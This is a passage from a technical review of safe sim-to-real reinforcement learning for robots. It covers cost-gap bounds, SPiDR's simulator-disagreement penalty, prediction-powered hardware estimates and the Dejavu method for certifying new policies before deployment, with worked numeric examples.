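The mistake comes from mixing two sets of weights. The average in the lemma uses weights that add up to 1, while a cumulative cost uses the weights γᵗ, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). As and colleagues put the step cost c and the lemma's full extra term inside the same average, although the average of c is only (1 − γ) times the cumulative cost. With consistent weights, the right-hand side of the lemma becomes

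1/(1 − γ) · E[c + γL_C · D_W].

The penalty per step should therefore be γL_C · D_W. For the car with the 1 mm error, that is 0.0495 per step, which adds up to 4.95 over a discounted run. The printed formula gives 4.95 per step and a total of 495.

The larger penalty is conservative, so the guarantee that As and colleagues derive from it still holds. But if the penalty were applied as written, at 495, no policy could meet a budget of 25. The error probably did not affect their experiments, because they replaced the whole constant with a number they tuned.

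### A bound that counts mismatches

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version that needs no distance between states. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the robot give to any event. A distance of 0.1% means that one could pair up simulated and real steps so that they have the same outcome 99.9% of the time. The bound is

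|cost gap| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) · (ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)).

Here c_max is the highest possible cost per step, ε₀ is the total variation distance between the simulated and real start states, and ε_T is the average distance per step between the simulated and real next states. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1, identical start states and a mismatch of 0.1% per step, the limit is

1/0.01 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.001/0.01) = 100 × 0.099 = 9.9.

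The highest possible cumulative cost is 100, so a mismatch in one step out of a thousand permits a gap of almost a tenth of that. The gap can be this large because a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to runs averaging 100 steps. About one run in ten would contain a mismatch, and the bound allows for the robot to incur the maximum cost at every step after it.

The possible gap depends heavily on the length of the run. With γ = 0.9, the same mismatch allows a gap of at most 0.09 out of a possible 10, or 0.9% of the maximum instead of 9.9%. A simulator that is accurate enough for short manoeuvres may therefore predict the cost of long ones poorly.

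### Why these bounds rarely certify a robot

A mismatch of 1% per step raises the total variation bound to 99 out of 100, which is too loose to be much use. Even a mismatch of 0.3% would require a margin of 29.7, more than an entire budget of 25. The bound is this large because it covers the case where every error increases the cost. On a real robot, some errors cancel out and others don't matter, such as a misjudged turn in the middle of an empty floor.

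Total variation also treats small errors the same as large ones. If the simulator always puts the car 0.1 mm from where the real car always ends up, the total variation distance is 100%. The limit on the gap is then 9,900, even though the gap can't exceed 100. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 mm, which is why Lemma 4.1 is more useful for robots that move smoothly.

The lemma requires a finite L_C, which the costs for the car and the Go1 don't strictly have. Moving a joint even slightly past its soft limit switches the cost from 0 to 1. An engineer could make the cost rise gradually instead, but if it rose from 0 to 1 over 1 cm, L_C would probably be around 100 per metre or more.

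The way As and colleagues measure distance is also inconsistent. They add up the differences in each component of the state for L_C but use the straight-line distance for D_W. With k components, the sum can be up to √k times the straight-line distance. For a state of six numbers, the lemma's extra term could therefore be too small by a factor of about 2.4, which errs on the unsafe side. Using the same measure for both quantities fixes this.

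Even when the mathematics is correct, calculating the margin requires knowing how much the simulator differs from the robot. A robot produces only one next state each time it acts, and it rarely returns to the same state, so measuring the difference across all the states the policy might reach would take a lot of data. With that much data, it might be better to measure the hardware cost directly. Tangri and Calliess use their bound to study how much hardware data a deployment test needs, but the test's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the bound.

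### SPiDR's margin

Since nobody can compute the true distance between simulator and robot, SPiDR substitutes the disagreement between simulators. At each training step, the program:

1. takes the current state and the policy's action
2. runs n randomised simulators for one step from that state, with the same action
3. computes the variance of each component of the next state across the n results, and adds these variances together to get v
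4. adds λv to the cost of the step
5. continues the run from the next state of a single simulator.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is separate from the λ that many training algorithms raise when a policy is over budget. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary domain randomisation.

As and colleagues tried between 1 and 128 simulators on the walker, the four-legged runner and the humanoid. Policies trained with eight or more stayed within budget on all three tasks, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. Their training code needs no other changes.

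The penalty seems to be larger for risky behaviour. In a run of the four-legged robot, disagreement jumped when the robot stumbled or flipped over. In the pole-balancing task, disagreement grew with the strength of the action. For any nonzero action, it peaked when the pole was near upright, where a small push can tip the pole either way.

In their six sim-to-sim tests, As and colleagues also compared the average penalty with the actual cost gap. The penalty was at least as large as the gap in every task, though only barely for the humanoid. This is good evidence that the margin was big enough for those six pairs of simulators.

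The choice of units matters because the variances of positions, angles and speeds all go into the same sum. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its contribution by 10,000. An engineer who changes the units or adds a component to the state may need a new λ.

### When the simulators agree and are wrong

Disagreement between simulators is a poor measure of the errors they share. Suppose three simulators predict the car's speed after it brakes, in metres per second, and agree about everything else. The penalty uses λ = 45, one of the values As and colleagues tried on the real car.

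| Situation | Predicted speeds | Real speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Dusty floor, which no simulator models | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| Dusty floor, with the same brakes in every simulator | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.6 | 0 |

The dust makes all three predictions wrong by about 0.6 m/s, but it doesn't change the penalty, because an error shared by all three doesn't change the variance between them. When the simulators also have identical brakes, the penalty is zero, and running a hundred simulators instead of three would not help.

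Two assumptions made by As and colleagues exclude these cases. The first is that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of all the randomised simulators, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is infinite if the real robot can do something that has zero probability under the mixture, so a real speed of 2.6 violates this assumption if no simulator can produce it. The second is that the simulators' predictions have some minimum spread in every state, which rules out the last row.

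Under these assumptions, and for a state space of limited size, they prove that, with high probability, the distance between simulator and robot is at most a multiple of v plus a remainder. One part of the remainder shrinks as n grows. The other part is proportional to the assumed limit on the divergence, and adding simulators does not reduce it. A large enough λ can cover that part too, but choosing λ requires knowing how wrong the simulators are.

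Another weakness of the variance is that it includes randomness within each simulator as well as disagreement between simulators. In the example with actions A and B, with many simulators, v at the start is about 0.2475 for A and 0.25 for B, so B, the safe action, gets the slightly larger penalty. SPiDR can still choose B if λ is just under 20. The penalty then adds almost 5 to the cost of each action, which puts A over the budget and leaves B barely within it. Lowering the budget by 4.95, to 49.5, would have the same effect.

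The race car tests suggest that SPiDR can work even where its assumptions are doubtful. None of the training simulators included tyre forces, yet the policies stayed within budget both on the real car and in the more detailed simulator. This is probably because the simulators' speed predictions differ more under hard acceleration, so the penalty favours slower driving, which reduces sliding. The penalty would not protect in this way against errors unrelated to differences between the simulators' predictions.

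### A stricter budget in simulation

The simplest way to add margin is to train with a lower budget. If real cost never exceeds simulated cost by more than 17, a policy with a simulated cost of at most 8 will meet a real budget of 25. But retraining with the lower budget produces a different policy, which may have a different gap between real and simulated cost.

On the real car, training budgets of 7.5 and 0 both left the hardware cost too high. An invented example shows how this can happen. A fast policy passes close to the obstacles without touching them in simulation, for a cost of 0, but slides into them on hardware, for a cost of 30. A careful policy stays well clear of them but sometimes clips the edge of the arena, with a cost of 3 in simulation and 5 on hardware. Lowering the training budget from 25 to 0 excludes the careful policy and keeps the fast one.

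A stricter budget amounts to a penalty that is the same in every state (As et al.), so it penalizes a policy that stays where the simulator is accurate as much as one that doesn't. A penalty large enough for the worst states may leave the robot barely able to do its task. Training algorithms, including the one used on the car, also struggle with a budget of zero.

These results cover only one task, one training algorithm and two budgets. A stricter budget could work well on a robot whose cost gap is small and similar for all policies, and it is much easier to explain than a variance penalty.

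### Training for the worst case

Robust training uses the maximum cost across simulators instead of the average, so the policy has to meet the budget in every simulated environment. The policy whose cost was 15 on nine cars and 115 on the tenth would fail, and training would have to continue until its cost on the tenth car was no more than 25.

Training against the worst simulator deals directly with the averaging problem, but it has drawbacks. The training program has to keep finding the worst simulator for the current policy, and the one with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward. According to As and colleagues, such methods typically require significant changes to existing training software. A single implausible simulator can also make the task impossible, since the policy has to be safe there too. And if none of the simulators models tyre forces, even the worst one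 can't reproduce sliding.

SPiDR can also become too cautious. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a different method, argues that SPiDR's penalty can hinder learning when the simulators cover a wide range of conditions. The penalty can grow quickly as that range widens. For example, the throttle range of 0.1–0.9 is four times as wide as 0.4–0.6. If the car's next speed is proportional to the throttle parameter, the variance in speed is sixteen times as large, and so is its contribution to the penalty for the same λ.

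Some evidence from As and colleagues suggests that λ does not need such careful tuning. In a pole-balancing task with several ranges of motor strength, λ = 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range but lost some reward. SPiDR also stayed safe in three simulated benchmarks run by Tangri and Calliess, but it earned less reward than their method, and they had to tune its penalty for each environment.

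### Is SPiDR really zero-shot?

In SPiDR, As and colleagues tune λ on the robot, even though they describe the method as safe without any hardware data. To find a range of λ to try, they record the typical size of v during training and choose values that make the penalty λv about as large as the cost, roughly 1 per step. On the robot, they try the largest λ first, then smaller ones until the measured cost closely matches the budget.

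As and colleagues argue that the first deployment is already safe if λ starts large enough, and that later tests serve only to recover reward that an overcautious policy gives up. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the engineer knows how large λ must be before the robot has moved. They suggest relying on prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. Making the penalty as large as the simulated cost doesn't show that λ is large enough, because both numbers come from simulation and neither measures the gap between simulated and real cost.

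The reply also depends on the simulators giving different predictions where they are wrong. On the dusty floor with identical brakes, v is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ.

Finally, a larger λ is safer only as long as some policy can still meet the budget with the penalty included. A penalty of 1 at every step adds up to 100 over a run with γ = 0.99. With a budget of 25, a policy would have to keep disagreement to at most a quarter of its typical level. If no policy can, training returns one that breaks the constraint, and the guarantee no longer applies.

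Lowering λ brings a different risk, because each new value produces a new policy, and the engineer may discover that λ is too low only when a policy exceeds the budget on the robot. Stopping when the cost is close to the budget also removes the margin the penalty was meant to provide, so a worn tyre or a dustier floor could push the cost over budget. It would be safer to stop while the upper confidence limit on the hardware cost is still below the budget.

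An engineer can make a better first guess at λ with a second simulator that includes some of the missing effects. The engineer lowers λ in that simulator until the policy exceeds the budget, then starts on the robot with a value well above that point. This still relies on the second simulator being wrong in different ways from the first, but a bad guess in simulation wastes only computing time.

*Physical AI* recommends that sim-to-real evaluations report how much real-world adaptation they used. For SPiDR, that means listing every λ tested on the robot, with the number of policies and trials for each, because only the results for the first λ are evidence of zero-shot safety.

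## Using simulated runs to sharpen a hardware estimate

A simulator that underestimates cost can still make a hardware estimate more precise. The hardware cost is the simulated cost plus the cost gap, and thousands of simulated runs give the simulated cost almost exactly. Hardware trials are then needed only to measure the gap, which may vary much less from run to run than the cost itself.

To measure the gap, the engineer runs the policy in simulation from the same start and with the same commands as each hardware trial. The engineer also simulates many more scenarios, drawn in the same way as the trials. With n pairs and N extra simulated runs, the estimate is

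(1/N) Σ F′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ).

Here Yᵢ is the hardware cost of trial i, Fᵢ is the simulated cost of the same scenario, and F′ⱼ is the cost of extra simulated run j. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and also use it outside robotics, for example to combine a few galaxy images labelled by people with many labelled by a computer.

Take the five trials with costs of 2, 0, 5, 1 and 12, and suppose the simulator's average over thousands of runs is 3.

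| Trial | Hardware cost | Simulated cost, same start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The estimate is 3 + 1.4 = 4.4. It is higher than the hardware mean of 4 because these five starts were slightly easier than usual in simulation (2.6 compared with 3). The standard error falls from 2.17 to 1.17. The upper limit by Student's t falls from 8.6 to 6.9, which is still above the budget of 5, so the policy doesn't pass.

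The simulator's bias cancels because F and F′ have the same expected value when the scenarios come from the same distribution. The expected value of the estimate is therefore E[F] + E[Y] − E[F] = E[Y], the hardware cost, however wrong the simulator is. The variance is

σ_F²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F)/n,

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the hardware and simulated costs, and ρ is their correlation across pairs. More simulated runs shrink only the first term. The second depends on how much the paired difference varies, so a simulator that was too low by exactly 10 in every scenario would be as useful as a perfect one.

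### How much weight to give the simulator

Suppose hardware costs have a standard deviation of 5. Ten hardware trials alone give a standard error of 5/√10 = 1.58. If simulated costs have the same standard deviation, their correlation with hardware costs is 0.8 and simulated runs are unlimited, the standard error falls to 1.0. If the correlation is only 0.3, the standard error rises to 1.87, because subtracting a poor prediction adds more noise than it removes. With equal variances, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

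*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying all the simulated costs by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the hardware data, and setting it to 1 gives the plain estimator. With unlimited simulated runs, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_F, which reduces the variance to σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.51, slightly lower than with hardware runs alone.

That figure assumes the engineer already knows the best weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the claim in *PPI++* of an estimator "never worse than classical inference" holds only for large samples. They derived the exact variance for normally distributed data when the weight is calculated from the same few pairs as the estimate. The last column of this table applies their formula to the ten trials.

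| Correlation | Hardware alone | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Best weight, known | Weight estimated from the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.67 |

An estimated weight helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.58 for five trials, 0.35 for ten and 0.24 for twenty. With so few trials, fixing the weight in advance is often better, perhaps using pairs from an earlier policy. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased. A weight of 0.5 loses little precision compared with the best weight when the correlation is 0.8, and is still slightly more precise than hardware alone when it is 0.3.

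Estimating the weight from the same pairs also makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the weight is chosen to make those pairs look as consistent as possible. On a protein dataset with 20 labelled samples, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true mean only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals. Setting the weight for each half of the pairs from the other half removes the bias in the estimate, but with ten trials the correlation must then exceed 0.58 for the simulator to help.

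### Sixty pairs on a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (October 2025) applied prediction-powered inference, in a method called SureSim, to a Franka Panda arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. The researchers used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to test two policies that had learned from human demonstrations. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took more than 2,000 other models from an existing collection for the extra simulated runs.

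Each evaluation gave a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (full success). For the first policy, this score was the average over five starting positions of one object, so 60 evaluations required 300 runs of the arm. For the second policy, each evaluation was one run with one object.

SureSim computes its interval by betting. For each candidate value of the true mean, the program starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against that value as the scores come in. If the candidate is correct, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The program rules out every candidate for which the wealth reaches 10, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. This method works for any distribution of scores within a known range.

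| Policy | Pairs | Extra simulated evaluations | Correlation | Hardware evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, trained on a tomato | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| Second policy, four starts | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Second policy, three easier starts | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | none |

The savings are relative to the same kind of interval computed from hardware scores alone. For the first policy, the interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The paired differences had about half the variance of the real scores, so the variance formula predicts a saving of nearly 50%. The actual saving was probably smaller because an interval that holds for any distribution also has to allow for the wide range of values the corrected scores could take.

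The failure in the last row is more relevant to safety. From the three easier starts, the second policy's average real score was 0.983, so the simulator had hardly any variation to predict. Subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. A policy that is nearly always safe poses the same problem because almost every trial has the same result.

The study measures general task performance, and a safety cost would be harder to bound. If a trial's cost can reach 1,000, an engineer has to divide it by 1,000 to fit SureSim's range. A budget of 5 then becomes 0.005, while an interval 0.16 wide corresponds to 160 units of cost. Student's t doesn't need this rescaling, but a few large paired differences can make it unreliable, just as a few large costs can.

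### Driving logs and a walking robot

The weighted estimator is an example of a control variate, an older technique that reduces the noise in one measurement by using a second, correlated one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it across test platforms. With the best weight, their formula for the variance is

(σ_Y²/n) · (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)).

With ten trials, 990 simulated runs achieve 99% of the possible reduction, so there is little reason to run millions.

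One experiment paired real drives through intersections with simulated versions reconstructed from the driving logs. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated drives, the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle was 82.9% lower than with the 138 real drives alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was above 0.9, probably because each reconstruction contained the same road and traffic as the real drive.

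Luo and colleagues gave a four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning 200 velocity commands, measured how closely it followed each for two seconds, and repeated the commands in simulation. The correlation between the hardware and simulated results was only 0.07, so the simulated runs reduced the variance of the hardware estimate by just 0.3%.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the command and the simulated error. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could not also be used in the estimate. The paper says that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 trials with 145 pairs and leaves out the 50 used for training. Based on the reported variances, about 6% more tests would have been enough.

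### Getting the pairs to match

The hardware trials have to be a representative sample of the scenarios in the large simulated set. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method requires this even though it assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions. If the extra simulated runs are easier than the trials, the estimated cost is too low, and neither the pairs nor the confidence interval will reveal the error. The safest procedure is to draw all the scenarios first, then randomly choose which to run on hardware.

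The robot arm study could only approximate this because its extra objects came from a different collection. The four-start version of the second policy had an average simulated score of 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. If the extra objects really were harder, the estimate of real performance was about 0.05 too low.

The scenarios also have to differ from one another. As and colleagues started every car trial from roughly the same place, so a simulator without random disturbances would predict nearly the same cost each time, and the paired correction would barely sharpen the estimate. An engineer using this method should therefore vary where the trials start.

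A simulated run and a hardware trial can end differently by chance, even from identical starts. Suppose half of all starts are safe and the other half lead to a crash 40% of the time, both in simulation and on hardware. If each trial is paired with a single simulated run, the correlation between their results is only 0.25, and the plain estimator has 50% more variance than hardware alone. Averaging many simulated runs from each start requires no extra hardware time, raises the correlation to 0.5, and makes the variance 25% lower than hardware alone. The robot arm researchers did something similar, averaging 20 simulated runs from positions slightly shifted from each real start.

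Hardware noise that the simulator lacks, such as a draining battery, lowers the correlation too. The engineer also needs new pairs for each policy, because the cost gap depends on how the policy drives.

If an evaluator computes both a hardware-only interval and a combined one, then keeps the narrower, the result misses the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. One version of SureSim avoids this by splitting the allowed error probability between the two, with three quarters for the combined interval and one quarter for the hardware-only interval.

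### Methods that don't need pairs

When engineers can't recreate a hardware trial in simulation, they can still use simulated data to reduce the variance of their estimate. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict real results from a mixture of real and simulated data, without matching runs, and uses its predictions as the control variate. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in driving and robot-arm tests.

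Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to decide how to bet. Before each hardware trial, their program combines the means and variances predicted by several simulators, giving more weight to those that predicted earlier trials well. It then bets against each candidate mean, and only the hardware result determines which bets win. A bad simulator therefore widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The interval also remains valid if the engineer stops after any trial.

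In their tests, which included a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of other methods with valid guarantees, but only about 10% narrower with at most ten trials. Some of the gain also had little to do with robot physics, because the "simulators" for two of the three robots were made-up probability distributions that supplied a range of guesses about the mean and variance.

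### Why rare crashes benefit least

Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of hardware runs but only 0.1% of simulated ones, and an engineer runs ten pairs, each with one hardware run and one simulated run. There is about a 90% chance that none of the hardware runs crashes. In that case the simulated runs almost certainly don't crash either, so every paired difference is zero, the estimate equals the simulator's figure of 0.1%, and the apparent standard error of the correction is zero. In most of the remaining experiments, one hardware crash raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimator is unbiased because the low and high estimates average out over many experiments, but an engineer who runs only one will probably get a tenth of the true crash rate.

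A better simulator helps only a little. If 1% of runs crash both on hardware and in simulation, and half of those crashes happen in the same scenarios, the correlation is about 0.5. The best weight would then reduce the variance by about a quarter, but the engineer can't estimate that weight, because 86% of experiments with ten paired runs contain no crash on hardware or in simulation. Even with the best weight, the estimate would be imprecise. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), the standard error of a plain average over n trials, relative to a small probability θ, grows as 1/√(nθ). For ten trials and a 1% crash rate, the standard error is about 3.2 times the crash rate. Reducing the variance by a quarter lowers it to about 2.7 times the crash rate.

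More simulated runs can't make up for too few hardware trials. After 60 hardware trials without a crash, the true crash rate could still be almost 5%, and that limit stays the same even if the simulator never predicts a crash.

The simulator may be more useful here for choosing which scenarios to test. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) looks for failures by using a control variate to predict the real system's average result near each candidate scenario. Trials chosen this way don't represent normal use, so a plain average of their costs would be biased. Weights can correct for this if the engineer controls how often each kind of start appears. For example, suppose starts near an obstacle make up 10% of normal use but half of the trials. Each of those trials then has a weight of 0.2, and each of the others has a weight of 1.8. The extra trials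 near obstacles give a better estimate of the crashes the simulator predicts, but a single crash from a start predicted to be safe counts nine times as much as one near an obstacle.

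## Approving a new policy before it runs

Every estimate described so far requires running the policy on hardware, and each trial exposes the robot to the risk that the engineer is trying to measure. For example, 59 trials without a crash show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes in at most about 5% of runs. But if the true rate is 20%, 59 trials would produce about 12 crashes. Stopping at the first crash limits the damage, although one crash can break a robot.

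An engineer who wants to improve a working robot has a baseline policy, which already runs safely on the robot, and a candidate policy, which would replace it. Ideally, the engineer would know the candidate's cumulative cost on hardware before running it on the robot for the first time.

### A laboratory stage with a backup policy

Engineers often test autonomous machines somewhere realistic but controlled, such as a test track. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) made this practice a training stage for a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms using a camera. They first trained two policies in simulated rooms with random furniture. One heads for the goal, and a slower backup policy takes over when a learned safety estimate predicts that the robot will come too close to an obstacle. They then fine-tuned the goal-seeking policy, with the backup switched on, in a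 simulated laboratory of 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts.

Training produces a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws a policy from it. PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, gives a lower bound on the average success rate in new rooms of the same kind, and this bound holds with 99% confidence. The bound is higher if the policies did well in the laboratory rooms, and lower if fine-tuning moved the distribution far from where it started.

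*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* compares these limits with results in new simulated rooms and on the real robot:

| Share of runs | Guaranteed lower limit | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

An earlier PAC-Bayes method with no backup policy avoided collisions in only 43.3% of its real runs, so the backup made a large difference. The real robot also did better than both limits. However, the theory covers only rooms from the same distribution as the laboratory rooms, and real rooms seen through a real camera may not come from that distribution. The proof therefore didn't guarantee the hardware result, though the result is good evidence that the laboratory was realistic. The limit is a weak safety standard, since it allows collisions in 29% of runs.

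### Choosing cautiously among ready-made policies

In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) accepted that candidate policies have to run on the robot and focused on choosing which ones to try. They built a large collection of policies in simulation, each with a different outcome. For a robot arm that hits a hockey puck, the outcome is where the puck stops. They simulated each policy under several conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and recorded its worst safety score.

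On the robot, a statistical model predicts each policy's real safety score, with an uncertainty. It starts from the simulated scores and corrects them after every real trial. For the next trial, the program considers only policies whose predicted score, minus κ standard deviations, still meets the safety limit, and picks the one with the largest expected improvement in reward. If the model is accurate and κ is 2, each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit.

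In the hardware test, the puck had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table. Kaushik and colleagues corrected the simulator with real data and ran eight experiments of up to 15 shots each, without a violation. When they relied on the uncorrected simulated scores, they counted an average of 4.4 violations per experiment. The correction clearly mattered, but eight experiments without a violation still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 31% on the share of experiments that would contain one.

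The 2.3% figure depends on the model being right, and before the first trial the model has only simulated data. The method would also need changes to handle a budget on cumulative cost, because its safety score is the puck's smallest distance from the edge during a shot.

### Testing a candidate on the baseline's logs

Tangri and Calliess don't run the candidate on the robot until it has passed a test. Their method, Dejavu, estimates the candidate's hardware cost from runs of the baseline:

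1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, and freeze it.
2. Run the baseline on the robot as usual, logging its states, actions and costs.
3. Reweight each logged cost by how likely the candidate was to take the same actions.
4. Clip the weights so that no single run can dominate.
5. Update an upper confidence limit on the candidate's expected cost as runs arrive.
6. Approve the candidate once this limit, plus an allowance for costs after the end of the logged runs, is at most the budget. If that hasn't happened after a set number of runs, refuse it.

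Suppose the baseline passes an obstacle closely half the time, with a cost of 1, and swings wide the other half, with a cost of 0. Its expected cost is 0.5. The candidate would pass closely only 20% of the time, so each close pass in the log gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, which is the candidate's expected cost.

Over several steps, the ratios multiply. The cost at step t gets the product of all ratios up to and including that step, but no later ones, because later actions can't affect a cost that has already occurred. Here is an invented run of three steps:

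| Step | Baseline's probability of the logged action | Candidate's probability | Ratio | Weight so far | Cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The baseline's undiscounted cost for this run is 2, and the weighted cost added to the candidate's total is 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, these become 1.97 and 1.77. Averaged over many runs, the weighted cost equals the candidate's expected cost on the robot.

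This calculation doesn't use the simulator. The probability of a run depends on the actions the policy selects and on how the robot responds to them. The robot responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy selected it, so its dynamics cancel in the ratio. A bad simulator may produce candidates that fail the test, but it can't increase the chance that an unsafe one passes.

### Clipped weights and unfinished runs

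The weight is a product of many ratios and can become very large, but the confidence limit requires costs with a known maximum. Dejavu therefore caps the weight, at e (about 2.72) in the experiments. If each step costs at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the weighted cost of a long run is then at most 272.

Clipping can only lower the estimate, so it makes the candidate look safer than it is. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the weights never reach the cap. An engineer can check this assumption because the unclipped weights average exactly 1 at every step. Tangri and Calliess call the average of the clipped weights the retained mass. If it is 0.9, clipping has removed 10% of the total weight.

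They also considered clipping each ratio before multiplying, as some learning algorithms do. If each ratio is capped at 1, the weights can't exceed 1, so the candidate's estimated cost can't exceed the baseline's cost. The test would then miss any extra cost the candidate adds.

The allowance for unfinished runs covers the worst case, in which the robot incurs the maximum cost at every step after the log ends. For runs of H steps, it is γᴴ/(1 − γ) times the maximum cost per step. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 36.6 for runs of 100 steps and 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps.

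### Checking after every batch

Dejavu's confidence limit is a betting bound, like the SureSim intervals for the robot arm, so it stays valid when an engineer checks it after every batch.

The program starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's expected cost is below the budget. The capital grows after each run whose weighted cost is below the budget and shrinks after each run whose weighted cost is above it. If the expected cost is at or above the budget, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An engineer can therefore check it after any batch and approve the candidate once the capital reaches 20.

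A simpler case shows the drawback of this flexibility. Suppose each trial has a cost of 1 if it contains a contact and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.05. With the largest possible bet, each clean trial multiplies the capital by 1.053, and the capital exceeds 20 after 59 clean trials, the same number the exact limit requires. But a single contact reduces the capital to zero, and the candidate can then never pass. Tangri and Calliess limit the bet to half that size, so a contact only halves the capital, and 27 clean trials make up for it. However, reaching 20 without any contact then takes at least 116 trials.

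### Sharing the error allowance among updates

A robot may get many policy updates over its life. If each test had up to a 5% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, 20 independent tests of unsafe candidates would have up to a 64% chance of approving at least one. Dejavu instead divides one total allowance for such errors among all future tests.

In the experiments, the allowance was 0.075. The method assigns half of it to the first baseline, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so the total never exceeds the allowance, however many updates follow. Several candidates may fail before one replaces the current baseline, so each baseline's share has to cover more than one test. The first test gets 0.01875, so the capital must reach 53. If that candidate fails, the next test gets 0.0094 and the capital must reach 107.

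If the first candidate passes, its allowance of 0.01875 carries over to the next baseline, whose first test then has an allowance of 0.027 and needs a capital of only 37. This is valid because Tangri and Calliess only have to limit the probability of a first mistake. Every candidate approved before that mistake was safe, so its test could not have approved an unsafe policy and did not use up its allowance.

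After a refusal, engineers reuse the logged runs to test the next candidate. This saves a lot of driving, but nobody may train or choose a candidate using the current baseline's logs or test results. An engineer could easily break this rule by seeing a candidate narrowly fail and adjusting the next one in response, which would void the guarantee. Engineers may still plan in advance to make each successive candidate more cautious.

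A separate allowance of 0.025 covers the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the budget is therefore at most 10%.

### The experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in three environments, with 20 training runs in each. Even the environments they call "production", where policies have to be safe, were simulated, so the tests used no physical robot. All budgets apply to discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99.

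| Environment | What incurs a cost of 1 | Budget | How production differed from the training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | Each step faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, up to 10% less mass, less damping |
| PointGoal, a robot that drives to a goal | Each step in a hazard region or by a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, different mass, less damping, actions one step late |
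| IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid | Each visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, compared with 50% |

Dejavu was compared with three other methods, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and SPiDR. CPO learns directly in production and limits only how far each update can exceed the budget. SPiDR trains in simulation, with its penalty for disagreement between simulators, and deploys every policy without testing it.

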